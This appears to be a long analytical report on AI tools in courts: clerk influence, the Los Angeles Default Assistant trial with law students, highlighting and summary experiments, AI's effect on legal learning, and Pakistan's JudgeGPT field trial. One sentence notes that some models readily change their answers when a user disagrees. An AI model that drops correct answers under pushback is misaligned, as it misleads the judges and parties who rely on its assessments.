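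Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, looked for clerks' effect on justices' votes, using 66,209 votes cast between 1960 and 2009. They estimated clerks' politics from their political donations, which they could find for 72 percent of 1,599 clerks. The main difficulty in isolating clerks' influence is that conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks. But justices usually choose clerks well before the clerks start work, so the choice reflects the justice's views when hiring. Bonica and colleagues therefore compared the change in a justice's clerks from one term to the next with the change in that justice's votes.

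Justices cast about 4 percent more conservative votes with their most conservative clerks than with their most liberal ones, or roughly two more votes in every hundred. The difference was 17 percent in cases that made the front page of the New York Times, 22 percent in legally important cases and 12 percent in closely divided ones. The politics of clerks who worked for the same justice a year or two earlier or later had no clear association with the votes, which supports the method. The timing is not perfect, because the former clerks who answered a survey had been hired only ten months ahead on average. Missing donation records, however, probably make the estimate too low, and a simulation suggested the true effect could be twice as large.

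Bonica and colleagues infer that clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them, reasoning that justices would delegate most in the cases they care about least. The evidence for persuasion in big cases is fairly good, but the evidence against delegation in small ones is weak because donations can reveal only influence that has a political direction. If a clerk in effect decided a dull tax case, that would not show up in these data unless the clerk's politics favored one side. Courts are also most likely to try software first in routine cases.

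In the early 1960s, Richard Posner, later a prominent judge, was clerking for Justice William Brennan and apparently misunderstood his instructions. According to Bonica and colleagues, he drafted an opinion for the opposite result from the one the justices had agreed on. The draft convinced Brennan and the others, and they changed their votes. Posner had effective authority over that case, but he gained it by persuading the justices, not because they failed to read his work.

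### Staff attorneys in the appeals courts

The Supreme Court can turn away almost any case, but the federal appeals courts have to decide the appeals that properly reach them. Levy found that for many of these appeals, a staff attorney reads the file first and drafts the ruling. In *Injustice on Appeal* (2013), law professors William Richman and William Reynolds argue that this arrangement has turned the right of appeal into something like a petition for certiorari, where only selected cases get judges' full attention. They argue that it most hurts prisoners, people without lawyers and others with little money. Their main proposal is to appoint more judges.

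Defenders of the courts answer that judges still vote on every case, that many appeals are simple, and that the time saved on those goes to the hard ones. Levy makes a version of this argument in *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource* (2013). Many federal judges have also opposed a large increase in the number of judges, arguing that it would make the law less consistent.

Both sides could be right about the facts, since judges may vote on every appeal and still have little basis for disagreeing with the draft. Levy heard about drafts being rewritten in the First Circuit, which is evidence against the bleakest reading, but interviews can't show how often a different staff attorney would have led to a different ruling.

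A court that assigns appeals to staff attorneys in rotation could use its own records to estimate how much those attorneys influence decisions. Suppose two attorneys each get 400 similar appeals, and one recommends reversal in 12 of them and the other in 40. If the judges decide independently of the recommendations, they should reverse about equally often in the two groups. If they instead reverse in 14 cases from the first group and 36 from the second, the choice of attorney changed the result in about 22 cases.

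### Replacing a junior reader with a program

Software can take over the first reading or assist the person who does it. Colombian law students have already worked alongside a triage tool, and some interns have used chatbots without telling their judge. A junior reader and a program are easiest to compare when one replaces the other.

Judges choose their own clerks, and not always on talent alone. Pham (2026) found in *Harvard Law Graduates Land Clerkships Across Federal Judiciary, Fueled by Alumni Ties* that federal judges who went to Harvard Law School hire its graduates at disproportionately high rates. An individual judge will usually have less say over which AI program the court buys. But a court can test a program on thousands of old files before relying on it, which it can't do with a new clerk. The old outcomes are an imperfect standard for that test, because earlier clerks' mistakes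 contributed to them.

The pattern of errors matters as much as the number. Suppose 28 clerks share a court's petitions at random, and one of them never notices an argument that appears in 280 petitions a year. That clerk would miss it in about ten petitions, while a program that read every petition and had the same weakness would miss it in all 280. If only one program in 28 had the weakness, the average number of misses would be the same as with the clerks, but a court that used a single program would have either no misses or 280.

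A second clerk will probably notice what the first one missed, while a second run of the same program may well repeat the mistake. But once somebody finds a fault in the program, the court can correct it and rerun every affected file. Clerks' errors are not fully independent either. New Supreme Court clerks all tended to be cautious in the same summer weeks, and most of them come from a few elite law schools.

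A judge can ask a clerk what the memo left out, and it helps to know who wrote it. Blake and colleagues recount that one justice's clerks tended to write slanted memos, so clerks in other chambers rechecked those cases carefully. A judge can also question a chatbot, but would do better to open the file, because some models readily change their answers when a user disagrees.

The judge remains publicly responsible for the ruling whether a clerk or a program assists. Within the court, a clerk has a reputation to protect, which encourages care but also the kind of caution that hurt summer petitions. Because a program has no such reputation, someone in the court has to be responsible for choosing it, checking it and switching it off, and it would be sensible to name that person before the first serious mistake.

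### What to measure a shift against

Anyone who claims that AI leaves authority unchanged needs to say who held it before. In the Supreme Court and many appeals courts, judges have not read every file in full for decades. AI triage should therefore be compared with the existing delegation to junior readers, including any checks the court has on them. Almost any triage tool would look like a large loss of control if compared with a judge who reads everything.

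Suppose a court's judges would follow the first reader's recommendation, whichever way it went, on 900 of 1,000 petitions. Software then replaces the clerks as first readers, and the number stays at 900. The judges have lost no authority, but authority over those 900 petitions has moved from a couple of dozen people to one program. If the number rises to 950, perhaps because the court has also stopped asking a second clerk to check each memo, the judges have lost authority over another 50. But if Richman and Reynolds are right about the appeals courts, even a tool that left the judges' share of the decision unchanged would preserve a bad arrangement.

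In a trial of an AI triage or summary tool, the comparison group should get the usual clerk's memo rather than the file alone. Before the software arrives, the court should also check its clerks' work by giving a random sample of files to a second clerk who hasn't seen the first memo. Otherwise, if the program turns out to have missed 20 good petitions, the court won't know whether its clerks used to miss more or fewer.

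## Experiments with law students: speed and accuracy

To measure the effect of AI, which old clerks' memos can't show, several research teams have randomly assigned law students to work with or without it. Students are cheaper to recruit than judges, and they have about as much experience as the trainees who often read files first. The experiment closest to real court work tested the Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court to check requests for default judgment in debt cases.

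### What the court had been missing

The team first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment without the tool. In 4 percent, a major defect, such as a lawsuit filed too late, should have prevented any judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have awarded less than it did. In 32 percent, the plaintiff should have had to correct the paperwork first.

A correction would probably not have changed the judgment in most of that 32 percent, so the first two figures matter more to defendants. They are also less certain, because four percent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 8 percent.

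A second sample is more worrying because the team found major defects in six of 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, and the court had not rejected any of the 92 on the grounds the team checked.

Law students also supplied the answers that the audit treated as correct. According to an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, three student assistants reviewed each file separately, taking 14 minutes on average, and the audit used the majority answer. The assistants agreed only 85 percent of the time on whether the plaintiff had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, so some of the court's apparent errors are debatable.

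### Sixty-six students and seven requirements

For the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training, which the team designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The team then randomly assigned them to two groups in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and marked every requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". Both groups had the same files and checklist.

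Only one group saw the tool's recommendations and page citations. The model was GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date.

The main comparison uses 204 case evaluations from each group. Students with the tool spent an average of 12.8 fewer seconds on each requirement, or 25.9 percent less time. Their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, at about 94 percent compared with about 88 percent.

| Requirement | What the reviewer checks | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Time saved |
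|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | Evidence supports the date, and the plaintiff sued within four years | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | Evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | Evidence supports the last address the lender had | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of title | Evidence supports each sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
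| Agreement to the debt | The file has a contract or a suitable account statement | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the records has sworn to them | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Consistency | The plaintiff asks for no more than the complaint did | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains are statistically clear only for the first three rows. The time savings are clear for every requirement except chain of title and agreement to the debt. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the tool saves the most time when a reviewer would otherwise search many pages for one fact. A contract is in a predictable place, so reviewers can find it quickly without the tool. Tracing who sold a debt to whom takes reasoning even after the reviewer has found the right pages.

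Citations save time when a reviewer checks a tool's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that finding a date in a file takes 60 seconds, opening a cited page takes 20, and one citation in five is useless, so the reviewer has to search anyway. Checking then takes 32 seconds on average. But if the tool reports that the file contains no date, the reviewer has no cited page to open, and a careful one has to search for the full 60 seconds.

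### Mostly fewer false alarms

The accuracy figures do not show which mistakes the tool prevented, but the paper also gives precision and recall for each requirement, and these imply approximate counts for all 1,428 decisions in each group.

| | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly marked "Not Satisfied", out of 1,339 | about 145 | about 75 |

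About nine-tenths of the improvement came from students no longer failing plaintiffs who had met the requirement. This fits how citations work, since a quotation can prove that evidence is in the file but not that it is missing. In six of the eight extra defects that students caught, the plaintiff had asked for more than the complaint allowed, which a reviewer can check by comparing two cited amounts.

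Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because defects are rare. Someone who marked every requirement "Satisfied" without opening a file would have missed all 89 defects but still been right about 94 percent of the time, the same as the students with the tool.

The trial's main gain may therefore matter little in Los Angeles, where the problem is that the court rejects almost nothing. The court needs to catch more defects, and the trial provides little evidence on whether the tool helps with that. Only 11 of the evaluations involved a defect of the most serious kind. Students without the tool caught eight of these and students with it caught nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

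The tool might still help the court more than it helped the students. Worledge and colleagues note that the unaided students were already much more willing to reject requests than the court had been, which left less room for improvement. A research attorney who now misses nearly every defect has more to gain from a tool that points them out.

### Ten minutes, four minutes and a checklist

At the pace measured in the trial, students would take about 5.8 minutes per case to check seven requirements without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. Even with the tool, they would be slower than the court's research attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. If the tool saved the attorneys the same 26 percent on 30,000 requests a year, the court would save about 520 of 2,000 hours. But the attorneys may already be saving time by skipping checks. In that case, the tool might lead them to check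 more in the same four minutes, which would be good for defendants but save no time.

Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative, because hurried people working alone would make more mistakes and so leave the tool more to correct. That is plausible, but hurried people also have less time to open the cited pages, so they could follow more of the tool's mistakes. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

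Some students followed wrong recommendations. The team counted cases in which an assisted student accepted the tool's mistake while an unassisted student got the same requirement right. They found a few such cases for most requirements, although students caught most of the tool's errors. The comparison is between different students, so it gives only a rough measure of over-reliance. It also covers a single session. After a few months of mostly correct recommendations, staff might check less, or they might learn where the tool tends to fail.

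The students added little to the tool's accuracy. The tool alone would have been right on about 93 percent of requirements, compared with 94 percent for the students using it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Courts still need a human reviewer to catch wrong recommendations, because a small average gain can include corrections that matter a great deal to one defendant.

If a student ran out of time, the software recorded the unfinished requirements as satisfied. Most requirements were in fact satisfied, so unfinished work usually scored as correct, but any defect in it counted as missed. Students averaged less than six minutes per case, so running out of time was probably uncommon. But if the unaided group ran out of time more often, some of the defects it missed may have been in requirements the students never reached.

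Both groups also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't include, so the trial measured what AI adds to a checklist. A court that introduced both at once could credit the software with improvements that the checklist would have produced on its own. Trying the checklist alone first would cost little.

### New outcomes, same decision-maker

Suppose a research attorney with four minutes to review the hypothetical $4,200 debt case overlooks the last payment date, and the judge signs the judgment. With the tool, the attorney opens page 14, sees that the claim is too late and recommends denial. The judge signs the denial, and the defendant no longer owes the money. The attorney has as much influence as before, because the attorney read the page and would have disregarded a wrong recommendation from the tool. Many of a court's outcomes could change this way without any shift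 in who decides.

If the attorney had accepted "not satisfied" without opening page 14, the result would have been the same, but the tool's output would effectively have decided it. Court statistics on denials would be identical in both situations.

Whoever writes the checklist gains influence in either case. The team wrote a search query and instructions for each item, and broke each requirement into smaller questions. A claim that fails any one question fails the whole requirement. If a reviewer wrongly answers "no" to one question in 20, a sound claim will fail a three-question requirement about one time in seven. Adding a question therefore makes the review stricter, even if the law stays the same.

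The on-screen list also affects what reviewers look for. None of the seven requirements concerns whether the defendant actually received the lawsuit. The court may check that at another stage, but the list does not prompt reviewers to notice a suspicious record of delivery.

Rules built into software can be slow to change. According to the earlier version, several judges were considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit second-hand statements as evidence. A judge can explain a new reading to staff in a meeting, but someone has to rewrite and retest a program's instructions. Worledge and colleagues built the tool so that a court can add or remove individual requirements, but they accept that encoding a court's practice makes it harder to change. Judges who want to keep control of the standard should approve the wording of the questions themselves.

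The tool may also affect who does the reading, because a program that finds the right page makes it easier to give the work to less experienced people. The Los Angeles court is considering handing this review to clerks. The team plans a year-long study there, which could show whether less experienced staff keep opening the citations.

When the team replaced defendants' names with names suggesting a different race or gender, the tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups, so this possible source of unfairness looks small so far. The team did not test addresses or spending patterns, which can also hint at a defendant's background.

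### Why highlighting helped and summaries didn't

A tool can also support a reader without recommending an answer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two forms of this support on 206 students from nine US law schools. They ran the experiment in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, with a model that Thomson Reuters already used commercially. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool and two of the authors, under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.

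Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them with the text still on screen. One group had no AI. A second saw a one-sentence summary of each complaint. For a third, software shaded words in the complaints, with darker shading for words that had more influence on the model's summary. The fourth had both.

Highlighting cut the average time from 1,338 seconds (about 22 minutes) to 941 (about 16). Summaries had no measurable effect on speed. Students given both aids were slower than those given highlighting alone, although that result is less certain. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups.

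The summaries probably didn't help because they didn't contain the answers the students needed. One described little more than a company's use of false information to collect a debt, but the students had to find details such as the state where the company had an address for legal papers. They still had to search the complaint, and they had the summary to read as well. The Default Assistant, by contrast, answered the exact question on the reviewer's screen and cited the page.

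It is less clear why highlighting worked. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers it had shaded, which suggests that it didn't help by marking the answers. Nielsen and colleagues also found no sign that it made students overconfident. In a related analysis of the same participants, they found that students divided their time between the parts of a complaint in much the same way with or without highlighting. Perhaps the shading helped students find their place in a long text.

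These results offer only limited reassurance about quality. The statistical test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences larger than about 7 percentage points, which is more than the Default Assistant's entire gain of 5.3 points. The researchers also used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested only good summaries and can't show how readers respond to one that leaves out a decisive fact.

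Students with AI did not rate the plaintiff's case any differently from students without it. That is mildly encouraging, but a single accurate sentence can do little to bias a reader who can also see the whole complaint. A page-long summary could more easily bias a judge who never opens the file.

The practical lesson for courts is to match the type of output to the reader's question. A one-sentence summary might work well for sending files to the right department. Highlighted pages or cited answers look like better choices for checking dates and amounts, and they also keep the reader looking at the file itself.

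### From faster memos to better ones

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Where quality did improve, the least skilled students gained most.

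That result was for GPT-4, and it did not hold for later tools. Schwarcz and another group of researchers later tested Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before answering, and o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before replying. Both significantly improved the quality of students' work. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* quotes the researchers as calling this the first evidence of consistent gains in quality across varied legal tasks.

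Neither trial tested what students understood once they no longer had the AI. This matters to a court because a trainee may have to answer a judge's questions about a file without the tool, and today's trainees will later have to notice when the tool is wrong.

### Taking the AI away

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, reports a trial with roughly 100 University of Minnesota law students who had finished their first year. The researchers expected AI to leave students with a weaker grasp of the law. The four tasks all concerned restrictions that stay attached to goods when someone resells them, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

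1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo explaining the rule. Half of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked alone.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. They had up to an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to new facts. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo, with a limit of 20 minutes.

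In an American Arbitration Association interview, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the researchers told students in the AI group to upload the sources, check the model's answer against them and ask follow-up questions. The results therefore apply to fairly disciplined use of AI.

On the first task, AI made the memos 50 to 70 percent better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Students with AI took about 61 minutes, only 12 percent less than the 69 minutes the others took. Those with AI probably used some of the time they saved on drafting for checking.

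The two groups did about equally well on the closed-book questions. They averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six, according to an article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Neither group could use AI in the third task, but students who had used it earlier wrote better memos than those who hadn't.

Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that AI had helped students understand the rules, and that this understanding carried over. As evidence, he noted that the advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the first memo. But students had that memo in front of them during the third task, so those who had used AI may simply have had better notes. The equal scores on the closed-book questions fit that explanation, because that was the only task students did without notes, but six questions are too few to detect a modest difference in understanding.

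A repeat of the trial could settle this by taking the first memo away from half the students. The distinction hardly matters for some court work, since a clerk can consult good notes while drafting a ruling. It matters more when a judge asks the clerk about something the notes leave out.

Readers of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students to absorb the material unaided, so the comparison favoured AI. Someone replying on behalf of the researchers said that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that a pilot had found the time sufficient, and that students were paid more for good work. The same person conceded that nobody had recorded how students divided their time between reading and writing, and said a bigger limitation was that the experiment split the work into neat steps that a real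 assignment rarely has.

The revision task went less well. Weak memos improved, but strong ones tended to get worse, by as much as eight points according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Schwarcz suspects that students were tired near the end of a three-hour session and let the model blur careful wording. That may be right, but some of the pattern would appear without any AI. A memo that gets a top score partly through luck will tend to score lower when graded again, and the weakest memos will tend to score higher. Since every student revised with AI, the trial can't separate the two effects.

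Midwest Frontier AI reports that the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under tight time limits. Four minutes per debt case is a tight limit. The advice may not rule out a tool like the Default Assistant, because checking a cited date is much simpler than polishing an argument. But it is a reason to be wary of letting hurried staff revise draft rulings with a chatbot.

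### What trainees might stop learning

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how a year of AI use affects a beginner. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that long-term effects are the biggest risk and that no data exist on them. He still bars his first-year students from using AI.

Evidence from outside law is mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave fraction problems to 354 people, some of whom had an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. Those who had used it did worse on later problems without help and were quicker to give up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards. In another, with 211 participants,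 access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later.

How people use the tool may explain much of the disagreement. In the second of those experiments, the gains came mostly from people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, similarly found that later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning on their own than on how often they asked for help.

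Court tools differ in how much reasoning they leave to the trainee. A trainee who opens page 14 and works out whether four years have passed is still practising that reasoning, but one who clicks "Satisfied" 300 times a day probably isn't. Nobody tested the students in the Default Assistant trial without the tool afterwards, so the tool's effect on learning is unknown.

A court could protect trainees' skills by having them review one file in ten without the tool, then compare their answers with its recommendations. At four minutes a file, a trainee who handles 60 files a day would spend 24 minutes on the six unaided files. The comparison would also reveal some of the tool's mistakes.

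### Can students stand in for court staff?

Law students are a bad substitute for judges in at least one respect. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools the same case materials. The experiment varied how sympathetic the case was and what the law said. The judges' decisions followed sympathy and showed no strong link to the law, while the students' decisions followed the law, with no strong link to sympathy. The two groups also consulted the documents differently and gave different kinds of reasons.

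Language models seem to apply precedent more like law students than like judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), a model decided cases that human judges had already decided under nearly identical conditions. It followed precedent more strictly than the judges did, and about as strictly as a group of students. If students and models tend to reason alike, trials with students could be misleading, because students may accept a model's recommendation where a judge would resist it.

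Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges, can plausibly show how judges decide. By that standard, none of these student trials can predict a judge's ruling. The objection is weaker for claims about first readers, because finding a payment date requires little discretion and many of the people who do this work in courts were students a year or two earlier. Nielsen and colleagues defend their own sample in a similar way, though they leave to future research whether students and professionals behave alike on such tasks.

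Even for first readers, experience could change the results in either direction. A research attorney who has seen hundreds of debt files knows where each document usually is, so the tool would save them less time searching. They might also spot a wrong recommendation faster, or they might be so used to granting requests that they pay little attention to a warning. Students in a four-hour study also don't face a backlog or a supervisor who wants it cleared.

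The student trials also did not test what judges would do with the students' answers. In Los Angeles, a research attorney's finding goes to a judge, who could ignore a correctly flagged defect or catch one that both the attorney and the tool missed. Testing the effect on rulings requires judges as participants, as in a recent field trial in Pakistan.

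## A field trial with judges in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in its courts in 2024. Most were in the trial courts, where judges hear witnesses, find the facts and write rulings with little help. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave many of these judges an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. Their paper, *Courts of Tomorrow*, reports the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system.

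JudgeGPT is a general assistant that doesn't triage incoming cases, and it has access only to the case file text that a judge pastes in. The trial can therefore show what judges ask for when they could ask a machine to decide, but not what happens when software processes a case file before the judge reads it.

### The tool and the three groups

JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with a library of 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, with a keyword search that picks ten passages for each question. Its footnotes link to the sources. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often the answers were wrong or how often judges opened the footnotes.

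The 1,559 judges in the trial, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, were all volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Each group took six 90-minute evening classes on Zoom, but the content differed by group.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work and checking its answers | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
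| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |

The groups are uneven because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, wanted more of them to take the targeted course. Different start dates complicate the comparison. According to a design note in the trial's registry, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the first 979 volunteers were divided only into those who would start at once and those who would wait until September. Only 218 of the judges with targeted training started at the same time as the other two groups.

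Judges in the control group also used AI, presumably ordinary chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of them said they used it in their judicial work at least once or twice a week.

### Training and use

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, while those with generic training logged in about 10 times and sent 25. Some of the first group had access for longer, but the gap remains when access time is equal. After 40 weeks with the tool, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, and those with generic training had sent fewer than 50.

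Some of this use was probably homework, since the targeted course set five assignments that required AI. Judges sent 28,703 prompts in March 2024, when the first course began, and only 5,253 in August. The number rose to 35,473 in September, when the second course began. By May 2026, only 234 of 1,531 registered accounts were active, so even with training, most judges did not keep using JudgeGPT.

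### More cases closed

Pakistan's published court statistics count cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare the output of judges with and without JudgeGPT. Instead, they calculated the share of judges in each of 118 districts who belonged to the first group of 487, then tested whether districts with a higher share had a larger increase in closed cases in 2024.

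Suppose two districts each closed 20,000 cases in 2023. In 2024, the district with no trained judges closed 25,000, and the district where a fifth of the judges were trained closed 26,800. The method attributes the extra 1,800 cases to JudgeGPT and its training course.

In the real data, an increase in the share of trained judges from zero to the median, about 20 percent, was associated with 1,848 more closed cases a year, or 6.3 percent of an average district's annual total. The economist David Autor called the gain credible in an IEEE Spectrum article, which Telkom University reposted as *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

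But this estimate is weaker than the random assignment of judges suggests. The statistics end in 2024, before the generic and control groups started, so the figure can't separate the tool's effect from the course's. A district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered, not only on the draw, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway. Mehmood and colleagues reply that districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand.

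The implied effect on each judge is also hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, each of them closed about a third more cases than before. Mehmood and colleagues put this at 38.5 extra cases a month, above the usual 115. Over nine months, that is about 346 extra cases per judge, and each judge sent roughly 200 prompts. Each prompt, including those for homework, would have had to lead to nearly two extra closed cases on average. A judge could reuse one good template in many routine cases, and the course may have improved working habits, but the figure still looks too high.

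The data may also have a problem. The paper's summary table gives the highest share of trained judges in any district as 48, though a share cannot exceed 1. This may be only a mistake in the table, but if the same values went into the main calculation, a few districts could have driven the result. Some of the paper's other checks are reassuring. The estimate stayed positive whichever region the researchers left out. It was also positive, though less certain, when they used the number of trained judges instead of the share.

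The number of cases Pakistan's trial courts close also varies widely from year to year, from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. The method removes changes that all districts share, but small differences between districts in the size of such an increase could easily amount to 6 percent. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts close more cases, but this estimate is too uncertain for a court elsewhere to budget on. The same is true of the estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saves $38.50, which assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT can replace ten without it.

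Nobody timed how long judges took to read a file. Trained judges reported about as many hours of legal research per week as the others, and Mehmood and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained judges didn't close more cases by working longer. If the gain of a third in cases closed were real, the time for research and writing would have fallen from about 37 to 27 minutes per case. The trial can't show whether judges spent ten minutes less on searching or on thinking.

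### Appeals and written opinions

Faster decisions could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals within the district courts, which a different judge hears. Appeals fell slightly where more judges had training. At the median share of trained judges, the decline was less than 0.2 per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of about 19. The researchers call this decline only suggestive and rely mainly on the absence of an increase.

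Appeals are a weak sign of quality, because a person who wrongly loses may lack the money or advice to appeal. They are also too rare to reveal a moderate number of errors. An average district closes about 29,200 cases a year and has about 565 appeals. If AI caused 100 wrong rulings there, and the losers appealed five times as often as usual, that would add only about eight appeals.

Reversals would be better evidence, since they show that a higher court found a mistake. Mehmood and colleagues note that reversals may take several years to appear.

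They also collected about 4,000 opinions that the judges wrote before and after the courses. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared pairs of opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42 percent for the control group. Under a more cautious statistical test, the difference could still be due to chance.

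Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the model can rate written quality, although it may still be biased towards prose that resembles its own. The judges also chose which opinions to submit, and may have picked their best.

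A clear, well-organised opinion can still reach the wrong result. The lawyers compared only the texts, so they could not tell whether a judge had overlooked a document in the file. John Zeleznikow, a law professor at La Trobe University, told IEEE Spectrum that judges worked faster in the trial, but that it is unclear whether the quality of justice improved.

### What judges asked for

The chat logs come closest to showing who decides. A language model classified each prompt to JudgeGPT by the kind of help the judge wanted. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, the judge wanted information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasons or writing an order from the bare facts.

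The averages for the 805 judges in the chat data are similar.

| What the judge wanted | Average share per judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 55% | Find precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction |
| A task the judge had settled | 17% | Simplify a judgment for the parties |
| Substantive work | 18% | Say whether a man accused in a smuggling case should get bail |
| Feedback | 4% | Criticise the judge's own draft |

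In a separate classification by task, about 8 percent of a typical judge's use was asking for the ruling itself. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that one said had belonged to their late father, then asked what should happen to the case. Summaries of pasted documents made up only 4 percent of use, so the trial provides little evidence about the AI summaries that other courts want.

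Judges varied widely in how often they handed over substantive work. The median judge did so in about one conversation in eight, but some did it much more, which raised the average to 18 percent. By May 2026 the platform had recorded about 135,000 conversations. If the average applied to all of them, judges would have handed over substantive work in about 24,000, though some of those were coursework.

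Compared with judges who took only the generic course, those with targeted training used JudgeGPT more to improve their own text and to produce summaries, and less to answer open legal questions. The course had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. Trained judges also more often made the decision themselves and then asked the tool to carry it out. IEEE Spectrum reports that training reduced the share of inappropriate delegation.

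Trained judges could delegate in a smaller share of their prompts and still delegate more in total, because they used the tool so much more. If training cut the share from 30 to 18 percent, then after 40 weeks a trained judge with 200 prompts would have delegated 36 times, and a judge with 50 prompts and no targeted training 15 times. A court worried about delegation should therefore count the cases it affects, as well as its share of prompts.

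Mehmood and colleagues regard text improvement and summaries as bounded tasks that are more likely to leave judges in control. That is convincing for correcting grammar but less so for summaries, which can omit a decisive fact. One participating judge told IEEE Spectrum that they now ask JudgeGPT for the crux of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it.

### Did the judges keep their authority?

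Judges kept their formal authority to decide cases, and JudgeGPT only advised them. According to the policy institute IPRI (2025), Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled in March 2025 that AI must support human judges, not replace them. Mehmood and colleagues conclude from the logs that judges do not appear to let the tool decide cases for them.

The logs only partly support that conclusion, because the categories describe what judges asked for, not how the answers affected their decisions. One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a suit in the family court. The classifier would count this as a request for information, but if JudgeGPT wrongly answered yes and the judge rejected the suit for that reason, the tool would have determined the outcome.

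Conversely, a judge might ask who should win, find the answer unconvincing and rule the other way. That conversation counts as substantive delegation even though the judge kept control of the decision. The classifier used only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies, and nobody matched the conversations to the rulings that followed. The fifth of conversations classified as substantive delegation could therefore overstate or understate the tool's influence.

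It is still too large to dismiss. These judges knew that researchers could see their prompts, and most had taken a course on responsible use, so judges who use an ordinary chatbot in private might well delegate more. But some of the delegated prompts may have been homework or experiments with a new tool.

Because participation was voluntary, the results may not hold for the half of the trial judges who did not take part. Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum that the judges were more optimistic about the technology than the researchers were. Enthusiasts might trust the tool too readily or learn its faults sooner, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Mehmood and colleagues accept that their estimates apply only to judges who took part, but point out that the sample was large and came from across the country, and that the judges used the tool in real work.

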